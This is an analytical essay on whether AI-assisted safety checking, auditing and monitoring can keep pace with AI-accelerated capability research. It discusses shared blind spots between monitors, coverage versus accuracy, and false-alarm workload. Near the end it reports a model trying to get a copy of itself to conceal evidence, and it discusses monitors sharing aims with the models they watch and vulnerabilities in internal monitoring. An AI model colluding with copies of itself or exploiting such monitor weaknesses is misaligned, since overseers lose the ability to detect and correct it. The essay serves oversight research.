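When checking is slow, an agent that succeeds almost half the time still wastes the researcher's time. Capability teams therefore have their own reason to invest in fast checks, and safety teams could use some of them. Slow checking also gives researchers an incentive to check less. A researcher who skips the 90-minute check seems to save three hours on every task, and any mistakes appear later or are never noticed.

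### Why checking might gain as much

Safety researchers at an AI company can use the same models as everyone else there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. OpenAI says it has already built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

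Some kinds of checking may benefit more from AI than capability research does. Cotra points out that ten researchers get much less done than one researcher working ten times as fast, because ideas have to build on one another. But a million separate transcripts can be divided among a thousand copies of a monitor, with each copy reading a thousand. A developer can therefore expand this part of checking by buying more computing power, while a capability team with a thousand extra agents may still have to wait for a training run to finish. Automated audits also gained from running many copies, though less than they would have if the attempts had been independent.

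The best direct comparison of humans and AI agents on safety research comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours.

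The agents used about $18,000 of computing power. At $400,000 a year each, the figure from the earlier payroll estimate, two safety researchers cost about $15,000 a week, not counting the computing power they use. The agents therefore closed four times as much of the gap for roughly the same money. They took about ten times as many hours as two people working a normal week, but they could work in parallel and no one had to recruit them.

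However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The work covered only one problem, which had an unusually clear measure of success. It shows that AI can automate a complete piece of safety research, but not how much of the field's work can be measured as clearly.

Code review provides some evidence from everyday use. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service. That would have been useful because the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through.

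### Why it might gain less

AI improves quickly where a computer can score the result. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make a small training program run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a model is hiding an ability, so developers can train an auditor this way only on problems they have planted themselves.

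Capability research also includes work that isn't scored. Anthropic says Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals, and METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. If judgement limits the speed of both capability work and checking, checking may not fall far behind. But an auditor who chooses the wrong test may get a clean result and not notice the mistake, whereas a capability team usually learns from a disappointing benchmark score that it chose the wrong experiment.

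Some checks are valuable partly because a person made them. Before letting an AI system act with fewer restrictions, a developer might want a person to look at the evidence. If that person's part is a tenth of the original work, AI can speed up the whole check at most tenfold, however fast it becomes, and at most threefold if the part is a third. Anthropic expects the same constraint in ordinary engineering, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it.

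The limits of human review would also slow capability work, but only if companies let nothing proceed without human approval. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Experts have also been poor at predicting the pace of capability work. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An evaluator who had hired and planned based on that forecast would now have too few new tests in preparation.

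### Checkers that share the builders' flaws

If the same model writes and reviews code, some of its mistakes may look correct to it both times. Anthropic's result on past incidents doesn't test this, because Claude was reviewing mistakes made by people. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. An automated reviewer might catch a smaller share of the bugs in that code than in human-written code, or a larger share if AI-written bugs are more regular. Anthropic could find out by repeating the analysis on incidents caused by Claude's code.

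Anthropic also uses Claude to judge Claude's work, including whether it succeeded in each session of the most open-ended coding tasks. The reported success rate on those tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. In another test, Anthropic asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. Claude was again the judge, although it could see how the session had turned out, which makes its verdicts more trustworthy. If a judge tends to favour reasoning like its own, part of the measured improvement could be growing agreement between similar models.

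Running more copies of a monitor does little about a weakness they all share. Suppose a monitor misses 14% of violations, about the rate in Anthropic's trials with Mythos 5.1. If a second monitor made its mistakes independently, only 2% would get past both. If half the misses came from a shared blind spot, about 7.5% would get past both, and 7% would still get past a hundred more copies. A monitor from another developer, or a simple program that looks for one specific sign of a violation, could be more useful than a better version of the same model.

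Shared flaws are more dangerous if they include shared aims. A monitor that makes unintentional mistakes will miss some violations at random, but one that has the same aims as the model it watches may miss the most important ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol once tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, which suggests that developers should measure whether a monitor is more lenient towards copies of itself.

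### Coverage and accuracy

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's figure for the first measure, about a quarter. This is much lower than the share of code Claude writes, because an engineer can lead a project while Claude writes nearly all of its code. As the AI-led share grows, fewer people will notice problems during their own work, and deliberate checks will have to replace that accidental oversight.

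The second measure concerns Anthropic's ability to oversee its agents' actions on its systems and to intervene. A figure for oversight can describe coverage, the share of actions that a person or monitor examines, or accuracy, the share of violations caught among the examined actions. If violations are equally common among examined and unexamined actions, the share of all violations caught is coverage multiplied by accuracy. Suppose one monitor reads every action and catches 60% of violations, while another reads 80% of actions and catches 90% of the violations among them. The second catches more overall, 72%, but the first would look better if a company published only coverage.

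Coverage is also easier to measure than accuracy. A company can calculate coverage from its logs, but to measure accuracy it has to know about violations that its monitor missed. Testers can plant violations to help measure accuracy, though a model may invent methods they didn't think of. Even at 100% coverage, if agents take eight times as many actions and misbehave at the same rate, a monitor with the same accuracy misses eight times as many violations.

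False alarms determine how much human labour the monitoring needs. Suppose agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. At five minutes per alarm, about ten people working full days can review them all. At eight million actions a day, the developer needs about 83 people, or a monitor with an eighth of the false alarm rate. If it does neither, it will probably raise the threshold for an alarm, and the monitor will then miss more real violations.

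Outside groups have begun to test the accuracy of a developer's internal monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July 2026, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified the fixes.
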